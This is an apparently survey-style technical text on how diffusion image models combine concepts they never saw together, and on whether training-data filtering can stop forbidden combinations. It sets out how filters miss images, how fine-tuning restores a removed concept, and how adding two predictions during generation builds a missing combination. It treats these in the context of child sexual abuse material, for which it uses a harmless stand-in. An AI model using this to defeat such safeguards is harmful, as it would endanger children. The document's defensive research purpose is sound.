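The multiplicative toy model describes how success grows with training steps, while the formula for $P_\ell$ gives the amount of data a model needs. In the cube experiment, all the training images were available from the first epoch, so a shortage of examples can't explain why the small blue triangle came twenty epochs after the large one. With the grammar, extra epochs on too few strings don't help, because the network eventually starts to memorize them. When Favero and colleagues instead supplied fresh strings at every step, each step also added new examples, and the levels again appeared in order.

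The toy model also differs in assuming that abilities are independent. A model learning the grammar can't learn which hidden symbols go together until it can recognize them, and each level requires $m$ times as much data as the one below.

Both descriptions can still hold, because probabilities can multiply within a level. A 32-token string contains 16 pairs. If each pair is valid with probability 0.9, independently of the others, only about 19% of strings have all their pairs valid. At 0.99, about 85% do. Steady progress on single pairs would then look like a sudden jump in whole strings, while the formula still gives the amount of data each level needs.

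A new combination also means something different in the two experiments. The cube model has to draw a small blue triangle because the conditioning specifies one. The grammar model has no conditioning, and if a pair of symbols never occurs in its training data, it can't distinguish that pair from a forbidden one. It can, however, produce new renderings of permitted combinations. A single pair of symbols just below the top of the 32-token grammar has $3^{30}$ renderings, about 200 trillion, so removing some of them from the training data would hardly stop the model from learning the pair. The theory doesn't cover removing all of them and then prompting a model for the pair.

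### Where images depart from a fixed tree

In the random hierarchy model, every symbol has the same number of parts in the same places, so the tree has a fixed shape. In photographs, a face can appear anywhere and at any size, and a hand may cover half of it. *Deep Networks Learn to Parse Uniform-Depth Context-Free Languages from Local Statistics* (Parley, Cagnetta and Wyart, 2026) calls the fixed tree a central limitation of the earlier work. In its model, symbols can expand into either two or three parts. The learner therefore also has to work out which tokens belong together, and the same tokens can have more than one reading.

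Convolutional networks and transformers still learned to identify the top symbol, and the amount of data they needed grew as a modified formula predicted. This supports the general mechanism, but the task was classification, the data were strings, and all branches still had the same depth. Parley and colleagues mention that even with fixed trees, learning becomes virtually impossible if the rules are designed to remove the telltale correlations. The favourable formula therefore depends on the rules being random, or at least not unusually misleading.

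A tree also cannot easily represent properties that affect the whole picture. Once the grammar has chosen the symbols for two eyes, it expands each one separately, so the eyes will reliably match in colour only if the colour is already part of both symbols. Lighting and artistic style would have to be part of every symbol in the picture. The cube, where style is a separate axis, therefore describes a "cat in sketch style" better than the grammar does. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* suggests that real language may also require dependencies on context. It also notes that a common mathematical description of images, which splits them into coarse and fine detail, is hierarchical but not tree-like.

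*Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples* (2026) points out that all valid strings are equally likely in the basic model. In photographs, some combinations are thousands of times more common than others, and the formula for $P_\ell$ has no term for these differences in frequency.

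## What the training data must contain

The grammar experiments drew training strings at random, so every permitted pair of symbols would eventually appear. Image datasets cover combinations less evenly, and a developer who filters one chooses both which combinations it contains and how many images it has. Would a model handle combinations missing from its training data better if it were trained on more images of the combinations already there, or on a few images of new ones?

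Sethi and colleagues tested this in their Visual Generative Lab, where they also trained the size and position models described earlier. The lab is software that draws simple shapes from exact specifications, trains a diffusion model from scratch on some of them, and measures the results with fixed rules. It covers six concepts, which the paper calls skills.

| Concept | Training values | Counted as correct |
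|---|---|---|
| Size | 16 radii from 5 to 20 pixels | at least 90% overlap with the right circle |
| Position | 32 by 32 grid, up to 18 pixels from the centre each way | within 2 pixels |
| Rotation | every degree from 45° to 315° | within 5° |
| Count | 2 to 7 circles | exact number |
| Shape | circle, square, triangle, diamond | best match among templates |
| Colour | eight colours | nearest of the eight |

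These are the ranges for training on one concept at a time. The experiments on pairs use shorter lists of values.

The network is a small transformer that cuts each 64 by 64 pixel image into patches of 2 by 2 pixels, turns each patch into a token, and puts the requested values in front as extra tokens. Sizes, positions, angles and counts are given as numbers. Each shape and colour has its own learned vector, so the input doesn't indicate that orange is closer to red than to blue. Sethi and colleagues usually generated 20 images per request. All the correctly drawn images they tested passed the scoring rules.

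### More combinations or more images

Coverage is the share of possible combinations that appear in the training data, and density is the number of training images per combination. Adding data often raises both, so Sethi and colleagues fixed the total number of images and varied how many combinations those images covered.

Four shapes and eight colours give 32 combinations. The models trained on 8, 16 or 24 of them, with 5,000, 10,000 or 15,000 images in total. Every shape and colour appeared somewhere in the training data, so only the pairings in the held-out requests were new. The number of images per combination ranged from about 208 (5,000 images across 24 combinations) to 1,875 (15,000 images across 8).

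At every training set size, accuracy on the held-out combinations rose as the training data covered more of the possible combinations, even though the models then had fewer images of each one. Increasing the training set from 5,000 to 15,000 images at the same coverage did not consistently improve accuracy. With 10,000 images and 75% coverage, the models got both shape and colour right on every held-out combination.

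A second series varied the number of shapes and colours, using about 15,000 images each time. The shapes-per-colour column is calculated from the published numbers, and both "per" columns are averages.

| Shapes | Colours | Coverage | Colours per shape | Shapes per colour | Held-out accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 25% | 2 | 1 | 38.4% |
| 8 | 8 | 25% | 2 | 2 | 42.0% |
| 4 | 16 | 25% | 4 | 1 | 59.1% |
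| 8 | 16 | 25% | 4 | 2 | 100% (one run) |
| 4 | 8 | 50% | 4 | 2 | 89.6% |
| 8 | 8 | 50% | 4 | 4 | 100% |
| 4 | 8 | 75% | 6 | 3 | 100% |
| 8 | 8 | 75% | 6 | 6 | 100% |
| 4 | 16 | 50% | 8 | 2 | 100% (one run) |
| 8 | 16 | 50% | 8 | 4 | 100% (one run) |
| 4 | 16 | 75% | 12 | 3 | 100% (one run) |
| 8 | 16 | 75% | 12 | 6 | 100% (one run) |

In the first row, the eight training combinations have to include all eight colours, so each colour occurs on exactly one shape. If red occurs only on squares, the network can fit the data by treating "red" and "square" as one feature. Adding a red triangle will correct this, but adding another thousand red squares won't.

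The percentage of combinations covered in training is a fairly poor guide to accuracy, which ranged from 38% to 100% at 25% coverage. Sethi and colleagues point instead to the number of colours per shape, because every setting with six or more reached 100% accuracy. But so did every setting with at least three shapes per colour, and the total number of combinations predicts accuracy about as well. Twelve settings, five of them run only once, aren't enough to settle which of these matters, but they do show that a colour or shape needs to appear in several different combinations.

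Chance also plays a large part at low coverage. The three runs behind the 38.4% have a standard deviation of 38.4 points, so some models combined concepts far better than others trained on the same data. The choice of training combinations mattered less than the variation between runs. With four shapes, eight colours and 50% coverage, five random selections gave 100% four times and 87.5% once, while repeated training on one selection gave between 68.8% and 100%.

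If a company deletes only the pictures of children drinking wine, its model will probably still be able to generate them. Both children and wine drinking would remain in pictures with many other concepts, and under that condition the small models almost always generated the missing combination.

### Some pairs need more coverage

Sethi and colleagues also trained models on eight pairs of concepts, with six runs for each. In these experiments, each combination had a fixed number of images, so higher coverage also meant more images and longer training. Differences between pairs are therefore more informative than the rise in accuracy within a row. For each pair, the table shows the accuracy of only one concept, the one that did worse at 75% coverage. If both reached 100% there, it shows the one that did worse at 25%.

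| Pair | Concept scored | 25% coverage | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour and position | colour | 97.4% | 100% | 100% |
| Colour and shape | shape | 93.2% | 98.0% | 100% |
| Position and size | size | 46.3% | 96.0% | 99.7% |
| Position and rotation | rotation | 5.6% | 73.8% | 100% |
| Position and shape | shape | 12.9% | 54.6% | 100% |
| Colour and count | count | 38.2% | 37.7% | 97.4% |
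| Size and shape | size | 26.2% | 50.5% | 72.3% |
| Shape and count | shape | 13.3% | 13.7% | 10.0% |

Differences in training and scoring help explain why the result for colour and shape was 93.2%, compared with 38.4% in the fixed-total series. Despite the nominal 25%, the models that scored 93.2% trained on 11 of the 32 combinations instead of 8, so some colours occurred on more than one shape. Their scoring was also more lenient, because it counted shape and colour separately. They had only about 3,400 training images, against 15,000 in the fixed-total series, which is further evidence that the number of images wasn't the limiting factor.

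The results for the two worst pairs reflect the set-up more than composition. With shape and size, a radius of 10 pixels gives a circle, a square and a triangle quite different areas, so the model can't carry a size over from one shape to another. Even so, two thirds of the size errors were triangles of a single size that came out about 8% too large, when the rule allows only about 5%. With shape and count, the objects stood close together in a row, and at 75% coverage some of them touched in 79% of the images. The scoring program then treated the touching objects as one object that matched no shape. Those images are flawed, but the 10% doesn't mean that the model drew circles when it should have drawn squares.

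### Values outside the training range

The models also had trouble with positions, counts and rotations outside the trained ranges, as described earlier for size. Average accuracy there was 29.7% for position, 51.5% for size, 52.5% for count and 68.0% for rotation. Returning the nearest trained value would have scored 7.1% for size, 11.2% for rotation and zero for position and count, so the models did generalize slightly beyond their data. For position, accuracy fell from 49% at 4.6 pixels outside the range to 11% at 5.8 pixels.

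The runs behind these averages differed widely. Ten rotation models trained on the same data with different random seeds were almost identical inside the training range. Outside it, four had an average error below 2°, three were off by 8° to 15°, and three by more than 40°. One of the three counting models failed on every new number except zero. A developer can't use good results on familiar values to predict how a model will behave on new ones.

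The results also depend on the architecture. A U-Net of the same size scored only 21.2% on new sizes but 79.6% on new counts. A model that worked on compressed images, as Stable Diffusion does, scored 7.1% on new sizes, though cutting the compressed image into smaller patches raised this to 36.1%. The exact limits therefore don't apply to other networks, but no design that Sethi and colleagues tried was reliable outside the range on all four concepts.

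Removing a whole concept value from the data should therefore work better than removing a pairing. Tests that use numeric values make it easier for a model to produce a value it hasn't seen, because it can extrapolate from 20 pixels to 21, whereas juice and water aren't on a scale that leads to wine.

### When one wrong value spoils the others

Unfamiliar positions reduced accuracy on familiar rotations as well as familiar sizes. With position and rotation at 75% coverage, rotation accuracy fell from 100% to 54.4% when only the position was new. Position accuracy stayed at 100% when only the rotation was new.

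Sethi and colleagues then trained one model on size, position, shape and colour together. Accuracy was 100% for all four on new combinations of familiar values. A new position reduced accuracy to 79.5% for size and 32.0% for shape, but colour stayed at 100%. A new size did not affect the other three. Two models trained without colour showed the same pattern, with shape accuracy at 20.4% and 59.9%.

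Lack of space on the canvas doesn't explain this. The new positions were 14 pixels to the right of the centre, and the largest familiar shapes extend another 14 pixels, which leaves 4 pixels to the edge. In two of these three models, more than half of the images with a new position contained a malformed object that matched no shape. The network had apparently not learned to control an object's position independently of what the object was, although this didn't show in its results on familiar positions.

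A diffusion model may not even learn horizontal and vertical position fully separately. Liang, Fiete and Liu (2024), in *Do Diffusion Models Learn Semantically Meaningful and Efficient Representations?*, trained a U-Net to draw a single blurred spot at requested coordinates $(x, y)$ on a 32 by 32 pixel image. If each coordinate has $K$ possible values, a network that learns a separate rule for each coordinate needs on the order of $2K$ examples, while one that has to learn every location separately needs $K^2$. With 32 values per coordinate, that is 64 examples compared with 1,024.

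Liang and colleagues tracked the network's internal values during training by reducing them to three dimensions. At first the values had no visible structure, and the model drew no spot, several spots, or one in the wrong place. Next, the values formed a disordered sheet, and the model mostly drew one spot in the wrong place. Finally, the sheet became an ordered map of the image, and the model drew the spot in the right place. Models trained on more closely spaced locations formed the map sooner, but models trained on sparser data also formed it with enough training.

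To test whether the network learned the two coordinates separately, Liang and colleagues spaced the training locations 0.1 pixels apart horizontally and 1 pixel apart vertically. If it did, it should have learned the horizontal coordinate first, because that coordinate had ten times as many values. Instead, vertical placement was generally more accurate, and the network's internal map improved for both coordinates together. The researchers take this as a sign that the network learns the coordinates jointly.

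The evidence is suggestive at most. Finer spacing gives more data, but it also requires the network to distinguish 320 columns instead of 32, which could make the horizontal coordinate harder to learn. The training grids also contained every pairing of the chosen values, so this experiment doesn't test whether a model can compose coordinates that did not appear together in training.

### Several objects in one picture

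*When Do Diffusion Models learn to Generate Multiple Objects?* tests coverage in scenes with more than one object. Its dataset, MOSAIC, has three tasks with 100 combinations each:

- a sphere and a cube, each in one of ten colours
- a coloured sphere at one of ten angles around a brown one
- one to ten spheres, all in one of ten colours

The researchers arranged each set of 100 combinations in a ten-by-ten table and withheld one, three, five or eight of its diagonals. Each diagonal has ten combinations, one in each row and column, so every colour, angle and number still appeared in the training data. They trained models of about 90 million parameters on 10,000, 50,000 or 100,000 images and used classifiers to score the results.

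Accuracy on unseen combinations fell as the training data covered fewer combinations. It fell least for the colours of a sphere and a cube, and most for the angles. With a U-Net, accuracy dropped sharply once more than half of the combinations were missing. Longer training didn't help, because accuracy had levelled off.

These results broadly agree with those on shapes and colours. Each value still has five partners after five diagonals are removed, and two after eight, which is about where the Visual Generative Lab's models also failed. MOSAIC is probably harder at equal coverage because the withheld diagonals are next to each other. With five gone, red spheres occur only in groups of two to six and only around half of the circle, so nine is far from any number the model has seen in red. Sethi and colleagues chose their training combinations at random, which leaves fewer large gaps. For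 two colours, the order of the table doesn't reflect how similar the values are, which may be part of the reason that task had the best results.

The studies' results seem to conflict on how much the number of images matters. In MOSAIC, accuracy on unseen combinations improved as the number of images rose from 10,000 to 100,000, although the combinations stayed the same. Differences between the scenes probably explain this. A centred red square looks nearly the same in every picture, so a few hundred images are enough, whereas two spheres can be almost anywhere, so each further image shows a new arrangement.

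Counting depends especially strongly on the arrangement. When the model had to control only the number of objects, it was almost perfect with 2,000 training images, because it had memorized them. It did worse with 10,000 and recovered only at around 100,000. With 10,000 images, the U-Net's best checkpoint drew one sphere correctly every time but ten spheres only 44% of the time. Further training made it draw too few objects, while the training loss kept falling and the pictures stayed sharp. Uneven data had little effect, even when the most common number of objects had about 7.5 times as many images as the rarest.

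Giving each object its own fixed area eliminated most counting errors. In a version with cars on textured backgrounds, it raised counting accuracy from 70.0% to 99.2% with 10,000 images. Similarly, after 1,000 epochs, Sethi and colleagues' models got 69.7% of familiar counts right when small circles sat on a regular grid, and 54.7% when larger circles were placed randomly. The grid version reached 100% with 3,000 epochs.

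But fixed areas barely helped with unseen pairings of number and colour. Counting improved somewhat, but colour accuracy fell once about half of the diagonals were missing. Learning to count reliably and learning to count in a new colour are apparently separate problems.

The MOSAIC experiment closest to the example of a child with wine paired everyday objects, such as a dog and a laptop. The training data included all ten kinds of object but left out some pairs. Accuracy on the unseen pairs fell rapidly as more pairs were left out, and the models often drew just one object. Low coverage can therefore prevent a model from drawing a particular pair of objects, but the model also fails on the many harmless pairs that are missing from the data.

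### Exact values, words and codes

The cube model saw triangles in only one colour and one size, but still learned to make small blue ones. This may be because its conditioning gave colour and size as exact numbers that varied slightly from image to image, whereas the Visual Generative Lab gave each colour a single label.

*What Drives Compositional Generalization in Visual Generative Models?* supports this explanation. The researchers trained a diffusion transformer on the cube's four training classes, with 1,500 images of each, and degraded the conditioning in two ways. When they replaced exact values with two-way labels such as "large" or "small", the model failed on some unseen combinations. When they kept exact values but hid each one 10% of the time, it failed on several, and it performed worst when they made both changes.

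Written prompts lose information in the same two ways, because "red" covers many shades and a caption may leave the colour out. The researchers compared exact values with text prompts, and also compared the diffusion transformer with MaskGIT, a different kind of image generator that represents an image as a grid of codes from a fixed list and learns to fill in missing codes. The researchers trained the probes for this test on all eight classes, including the unseen combinations.

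| Model | Conditioning | Training classes | Unseen, distance 1 | Unseen, distance 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion | exact values | 97.3% | 99.0% | 96.9% |
| Diffusion | full text | 74.2% | 71.4% | 48.4% |
| Diffusion | text with omissions | 76.6% | 62.5% | 1.6% |
| MaskGIT | exact values | 85.6% | 52.4% | 0.7% |
| MaskGIT | full text | 84.1% | 52.0% | 1.6% |
| MaskGIT | text with omissions | 85.2% | 19.9% | 0.3% |

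Other experiments gave conflicting results about text. In the Visual Generative Lab, replacing numbers with sentences encoded by CLIP left accuracy on the trained sizes at 100%, but cut accuracy on sizes in between from 96.8% to 13.3%. In MOSAIC, CLIP sentences slightly improved the results. Most of this difference is explained by what the sentences replaced. MOSAIC's models normally received a separate label for each colour or number, and a sentence contains at least as much information as those labels. In the other two studies, the sentences replaced exact numbers. The damage therefore seems to come from the information that the words leave out, and not necessarily from the text encoder.

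The gap between the diffusion model and MaskGIT has a different cause. The two differ in several respects, so the researchers changed these one at a time:

1. They gave the diffusion model the image compressor from a code-based system. It still composed well by the end of training.
2. They tested MAR, which fills in missing parts of an image like MaskGIT, but with a diffusion loss. It also composed well.
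3. They tested GIVT, which resembles MaskGIT but predicts continuous numbers instead of picking a code from the list. This brought most of the improvement.

The remaining explanation is the training objective, meaning what the network has to predict. A test with models that generate an image piece by piece in a fixed order gave the same result. On the class at distance 2, the version that picked codes got 6.2% and the one that predicted continuous values got 46.9%. Predicting continuous values therefore helps, but it isn't enough by itself to match the diffusion model's 96.9%.

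The researchers also partly repaired MaskGIT by adding a loss that made it predict its own internal values for hidden parts of the image. When they switched off neurons linked to colour, the repaired model's accuracy dropped by 38 percentage points on combinations that differed in colour and by 5 points on those that differed in shape. In ordinary MaskGIT, the drops were 18 and 15 points, so the neurons for the two concepts seem to overlap more. The researchers acknowledge that they can only guess why continuous objectives should favour separation.

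### Released models

Large models have seen far more combinations than any of these, but their training captions are uneven. In LAION-2B, a set of captioned web images used to train many text-to-image models, "in front of" occurs more than ten times as often as "left of" or "right of". On GenEval, which uses object detectors to check generated images, text-to-image models typically score above 80% with one object but often below 50% on tasks with several, according to *When Do Diffusion Models learn to Generate Multiple Objects?*.

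More training on relevant images doesn't always help. The same researchers fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3 on 1,500 captioned images for each of two tasks. The model got better at placing objects relative to each other but worse at counting, as the small models had.

Sethi and colleagues prompted eight openly available models for red circles on a white background with a given number, position or size, and for red arrows in a given direction. FLUX.2 klein, with 4 billion parameters, is the only one from 2026, and the test includes no closed commercial systems. The prompts also check one property at a time, so they set a rather low bar for models that people use for whole scenes. These are five of the eight:

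| Model | Position | Rotation | Count | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PixArt-Σ | 11.1% | 13.8% | 32.5% | 26.7% |
| HunyuanDiT | 11.1% | 18.1% | 30.0% | 22.8% |
| Shuttle 3 | 61.2% | 31.7% | 49.2% | 16.7% |
| FLUX.1 Krea | 32.2% | 35.6% | 41.0% | 20.0% |
| FLUX.2 klein | 89.4% | 74.4% | 58.0% | 16.7% |

FLUX.2 klein was far ahead on position and rotation. It also scored best on counting, but when asked for one to ten circles, it still drew the wrong number in about two pictures out of five. On size, none of the eight models did better than chance, even though the scoring allowed an error of 25%. When a prompt asked for a circle 100 pixels wider, the models drew circles that were only 1 to 8 pixels wider on average.

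## Filtering the training data and fine-tuning afterwards

Deleting every training image of a combination doesn't reliably stop a model from generating it, as the small blue triangle in the cube experiment showed.

In *Position*, Kale, Portnoff and colleagues (2026) trained models with about 295 million parameters on CelebA portraits of blonde people without glasses and of people with glasses who weren't blonde. The models also produced blonde people with glasses, even though the training data contained no such portraits for a filter to remove.

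A developer therefore has to remove one of the parts, and no filter catches every image.

### How many images are enough

Okawa and colleagues used the shapes task to measure how many images a model needs to learn a concept value. They varied the number of images in one training class from 0 to 300. In one series they varied the large blue circles, the model's only examples of blue, and in the other they varied the large red triangles, its only examples of triangles.

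About 10 blue circles were enough for the model to learn to change colours. Learning to change shapes took more images, and the ability appeared only once the number of red triangles passed a threshold. (Okawa and colleagues name size as the concept that needs more images on their project page, but the class they varied in the paper differs from the base class in shape.) In both series, the model needed more images to draw unseen combinations than to draw the training classes.

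Filtering a large dataset is expensive and will almost certainly miss some images, but Okawa and colleagues suggest that the missed images may not matter if their number is below the threshold.

The suggestion applies to whole concept values, though. The 10 images are blue circles, and the model needed no images of small blue triangles to generate them. For children drinking wine, the threshold would apply to all pictures of wine or all pictures of children.

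The filter would also have to be very good. If each training class originally had 1,250 images, a quarter of the 5,000, the filter would have to catch more than 99% of the blue circles to leave fewer than 10. The experiment doesn't show whether the number of remaining images matters or their share of the dataset, so it is unclear how this scales up. If the number matters, larger datasets are harder to clean, because removing 99.9% of a million images still leaves 1,000.

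The threshold may also depend on how long the model trains. Okawa and colleagues found that a model needs far more training steps to combine a concept value that is rare in its data. A model that fails with five blue circles might succeed with more training. It might also have the ability already, but ordinary requests don't bring it out, as in the experiment with women and hats.

Imperfect filtering is most likely to be enough for a concept that is already rare, easy to detect and hard to learn. But colour and shape had different thresholds even in this simple task, so a developer can't assume that either threshold applies to wine.

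Kale and colleagues found something like a threshold with faces. They kept 4,000 portraits with one hair colour and varied the number of portraits with glasses. With 750 of these, about 0.1% of the generated images showed a blonde person with glasses, and with 1,000, 1.5% did. Someone would need to generate about 3,000 images at the first rate, or about 200 at the second, to have a 95% chance of getting at least one such image.

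In a second test, Kale and colleagues used black hair and a different way of generating images. This time, 64 portraits with glasses gave a success rate of about 10%, and 250 gave 27%. The change of hair colour makes the comparison slightly less exact, but it is unlikely to explain such a large gap. A weak test can therefore make it seem that a filter has pushed a concept below its threshold when it hasn't. They conclude that partial cleaning may work, but that it has to meet a high standard.

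### When one value always comes with another

In one experiment, Okawa and colleagues did get a model that couldn't produce a combination although its parts were in the data. They trained it on large red circles, large red triangles, large blue circles and small blue triangles. (The paper's text calls the blue circles small here, but then the data would include small circles, which are what the model failed to draw.)

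Every concept value occurs in this set, and all four missing classes are at distance 1. When asked for a small circle, red or blue, the model still drew a small triangle, although by concept distance this task should be easier than the original one, where the small blue triangle was at distance 2.

Every small object in this training data is a triangle, so the network can fit the data equally well whether it treats the size value as "small" or as "small triangle". Shape and colour are less ambiguous because the large red circle differs from the large red triangle only in shape and from the large blue circle only in colour, whereas no two training classes differ only in size.

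The ambiguity makes the mistake possible but not inevitable, since the original cube model worked despite a similar ambiguity. Okawa and colleagues also trained on two mirrored versions of the new set. One led to the same mistake, while the other gave correct images for every class. The network's bias towards small triangles probably matters too.

A developer who wanted to create this kind of confusion on purpose might not succeed by deleting pictures of children with wine. Wine would then appear only with adults, just as "small" appeared only with triangles, but the remaining data would still include adults drinking juice and adults drinking wine, which differ only in the drink. In this respect the data would resemble the original cube, where the model learned the missing combination. Even a successful confusion might not be secure, because Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues could often separate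 such tied concepts by steering the model when prompts failed.

### Adding the missing classes later

If a model has learned the wrong rule, the natural remedy is fine-tuning, which means continuing to train it on additional examples. Okawa and colleagues tried this in three separate runs, each with one of the missing classes:

- **Large blue triangles.** The model still drew small triangles when asked for small circles, even with a learning rate as high as in the original training.
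- **Small red circles.** The new class "overwrote" what the model had learned before, and it lost abilities such as getting the colour and shape of large blue triangles right.
- **Small blue circles.** The model again forgot earlier concepts.

The large blue triangles differ from the small blue triangles only in size, so they gave the model the comparison that the original data lacked. The model still didn't learn to change size separately. However, every small object was still a triangle, so the wrong rule continued to fit the data.

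Small circles contradict the wrong rule, but adding them damaged other abilities. The large blue triangle was especially vulnerable in those two runs because the model had never trained on it. The model could only produce it by combining "blue" with "triangle", and no training image corrected the network when that combination started to fail. A developer who fine-tunes a model to change one combination should therefore also test unseen combinations of the other concepts, because good results on the training classes don't show that the model can still produce them.

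The stage at which a class is added to the training data also seems to matter. The model trained on the original cube data, which included small red circles from the start, learned all eight classes. The two training sets differ in another class too, so this isn't a controlled comparison. The network is also tiny, and larger models that have seen each concept in many settings may be easier to correct.

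### Filtering captioned photographs

The most detailed test on captioned photographs concerns child sexual abuse material. A model trained on ordinary pictures of children and sexual pictures of adults might combine the two, so removing known abuse material from its training data may not be enough. In *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) tested whether removing pictures of children would help. For legal and ethical reasons, they used a child wearing glasses as a harmless stand-in for the forbidden combination.

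Creţu and colleagues tried more than 20 automatic methods for detecting children in pictures, and none found every child. The best one detected 94% of the pictures of children in its test set, but it also flagged 35% of the pictures without children. They applied it to two web datasets of 2.3 million and 34 million images. It removed about 27% of each, and by their estimate it still missed at least 9,800 pictures of children in the smaller dataset and about 519,000 in the larger one.

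They then trained text-to-image models from scratch on the filtered and unfiltered data, and human raters judged the images. Filtering made the stand-in harder to produce, but 12 attempts or fewer were enough for a 95% chance of at least one success, which corresponds to a success rate of at least one in five. Raters also judged the children in the filtered models' images to be at least six years older than those in the unfiltered models' images.

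The model trained on the larger dataset needed fewer attempts. The filter missed more pictures of children in that dataset, but it also missed a larger share of them, about 13% compared with 6%, so the comparison doesn't show whether the number or the share matters more.

The filter may have missed some pictures of children with glasses, so the study doesn't isolate compositional generalization the way the experiment by Kale and colleagues does. It is better evidence of what a developer can expect from existing filters. It is uncertain how well glasses represent the real case, since they appear on many kinds of faces and may be easier to combine with a child than other concepts.

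Further training on pictures of children nearly restored the filtered models' original ability to produce the stand-in. Creţu and colleagues also tested perfect filtering with a cartoon creature that first appeared after Stable Diffusion v1.4 was trained. Prompts alone never produced the creature. After fine-tuning on pictures of it, the model could draw it, and 87 of 100 test images showed it wearing glasses.

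This fine-tuning worked where the fine-tuning on shapes failed, but the tasks differ. The creature was new to the model, so the model had no earlier rule about it to unlearn, and it already knew glasses from many other pictures. The small model trained on shapes had to separate two concepts it had learned as one. Its failure therefore gives a developer no reason to expect that other people will struggle to fine-tune a missing concept back into a model.

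### What else the filter removes

Filtering can also damage concepts that share images with the one removed. After Creţu and colleagues filtered images of children out of two training datasets, the model trained on the larger one had more trouble drawing playgrounds, and its pictures of women looked more like paintings. Both filtered models drew older women when prompted for mothers. A standard measure of image quality mostly showed no significant change, so they found the damage only by testing related concepts one by one. A filter with fewer false alarms reduced some of these effects but caused new ones.

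A broader filter is safer but further limits the harmless images a model can generate. Creţu and colleagues cite an earlier model trained on data without people, whose developers couldn't get it to generate images of people, even harmless ones.

A narrow filter for forbidden combinations has a different problem, because it can recognize only what it was trained to detect. *When Safe Concepts Become Unsafe* (2026) trained image detectors on harmful combinations of individually harmless concepts. The share of harmful images that one detector correctly identified rose from 21% to 91% on test images from the same collection as the training images. The detectors were less reliable on pairs of concepts they hadn't been trained on.

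In *Pristine Models*, Sundara Rajan, Singh and colleagues (2026) try to avoid losing useful images by training on all the data. They give the network a separate branch for the unwanted concepts and remove that branch before anyone uses the model. They turn a caption such as "a dark assault rifle resting on sand" into two prompts. "An assault rifle" goes to the removable branch, and "a dark object resting on sand" goes to a shared one, so the model can still learn from the lighting and the sand.

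They tested this on ImageNet by treating 131 classes of dogs and related animals as safe and the other 869 as unsafe. The table shows how often a classifier recognized the requested class, for two kinds of network.

| Training | Safe classes, U-Net | Unsafe classes, U-Net | Safe classes, transformer | Unsafe classes, transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe images only | 80% | 2% | 79% | 0% |
| All images | 82% | 67% | 83% | 56% |
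| All images, unsafe branch removed | 81% | 0% | 91% | 0% |

Filtering reduced accuracy on the safe classes only slightly, even though it removed most of the dataset. It reduced variety more. On a 0-to-1 measure of how much of the variety in real photographs the generated images cover, the filtered U-Net scored 0.57, compared with 0.68 for the one trained on everything and 0.70 for the one with the removable branch.

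The method is meant for concepts that a developer can name in advance, such as weapons. It probably wouldn't prevent a new combination of harmless parts, because it relies on the remaining network to combine concepts freely. In a small test with handwritten digits, Sundara Rajan and colleagues trained the model on only thin examples of 0 to 4, but on both thin and thick examples of the unwanted digits 5 to 9. With the unsafe branch removed, the model could draw thick versions of 0 to 4. Drawing a child with wine would likewise require the model to combine concepts it hadn't seen together.

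### Guidance on keeping data apart

Child-safety guidance already takes into account models' ability to combine concepts. In *Safety by Design for Generative AI* (2024), Thorn, a nonprofit that develops technology against child sexual abuse, asks developers to remove abuse material from their training data and to keep pictures of children out of datasets that contain adult sexual content. It lists the paper on coloured shapes by Okawa and colleagues as background reading. Thorn limits the second request to open-source models and asks for "best efforts".

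Several companies have adopted the principles behind this guidance. Meta (2024) names compositional generalization as one way models can come to produce abuse material, and Stability AI's *Generative AI Principles to Prevent Child Sexual Abuse* commit the company to separating the data. Thorn's *Safety by Design* (2025) still said that removing abuse material alone "isn't enough" and that more companies needed measures against unwanted combinations. That progress report relies partly on company information that Thorn didn't verify.

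IEEE, an engineering association that publishes technical standards, is also developing a recommended practice for child safety in open and closed generative models. According to Thorn, the working group voted in September 2025 to send its draft to ballot. In mid-2026, IEEE's *Enabling Trustworthy Digital Experiences for Children* still listed the recommended practice without a publication year.

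Thorn expects separating the data to have a significant impact by making models harder to misuse, either directly or after fine-tuning. Creţu and colleagues' results support only a small effect on direct misuse. They conclude that filtering images of children out of the training data gives limited protection to closed models and none to open ones, whose users can fine-tune the missing concept back in. Thorn's guidance asks developers to separate the data for open models specifically. Removing the adult content instead isn't reliable either. Creţu and colleagues note that developers trained Stable Diffusion 2 without the images that a filter had rated most explicit, but other researchers later showed that it could still produce sexual images.

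## Combining and subtracting concepts by adding predictions

Users of an open model can also try to build a missing combination during generation, without fine-tuning. At every denoising step, they can run the network once with the prompt "a child" and once with "a glass of wine", then add the two predictions. The cube model, by contrast, received shape, size and colour in a single request. Subtracting a prediction can keep something out of a picture, and one well-known erasure method trains a model to make the subtraction permanent.

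### Scores and sums

The arithmetic uses the score, which is the gradient of the log probability of a noisy image:

$$s(x_t) = \nabla_{x_t} \log p_t(x_t)$$

It gives the direction in which to change the pixel values so that the image becomes more probable as quickly as possible. A network that predicts noise also provides the score, because

$$s(x_t) \approx -\frac{\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}$$

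The score points toward more probable images, in the opposite direction from the predicted noise. At a given noise level, the two differ only by a constant factor, so adding noise predictions is equivalent to adding scores.

*Compositional Visual Generation with Composable Diffusion Models* (2022) introduced an AND operation for diffusion models. It assumes that concepts $a$ and $b$ are independent given the image, so that $P(a,b\mid x) = P(a\mid x)\,P(b\mid x)$. The rest takes three lines:

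$$\begin{aligned}
p(x\mid a,b) &\propto p(x)\,P(a\mid x)\,P(b\mid x)\\
&\propto \frac{p(x\mid a)\,p(x\mid b)}{p(x)}\\
s(x\mid a,b) &= s(x\mid a)+s(x\mid b)-s(x)
\end{aligned}$$

The top line applies Bayes' rule and the independence assumption. The middle line uses Bayes' rule again to replace each $P(\cdot\mid x)$, and the bottom line takes the gradient of the logarithm. Both conditional scores include the general pull towards realistic images, so the formula subtracts the unconditional score once.

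### Why the sum is inexact during denoising

The independence assumption is mostly harmless for a finished picture, because the picture clearly shows whether the shape is a triangle and whether it is blue. In a very noisy image, neither is clear, so the probabilities depend on how often that shape and color occur together in the training data. Suppose the training data contain equal numbers of red circles, red triangles and blue circles. A third of the images are blue and a third are triangles, so independence would imply that a ninth are blue triangles, but none are.

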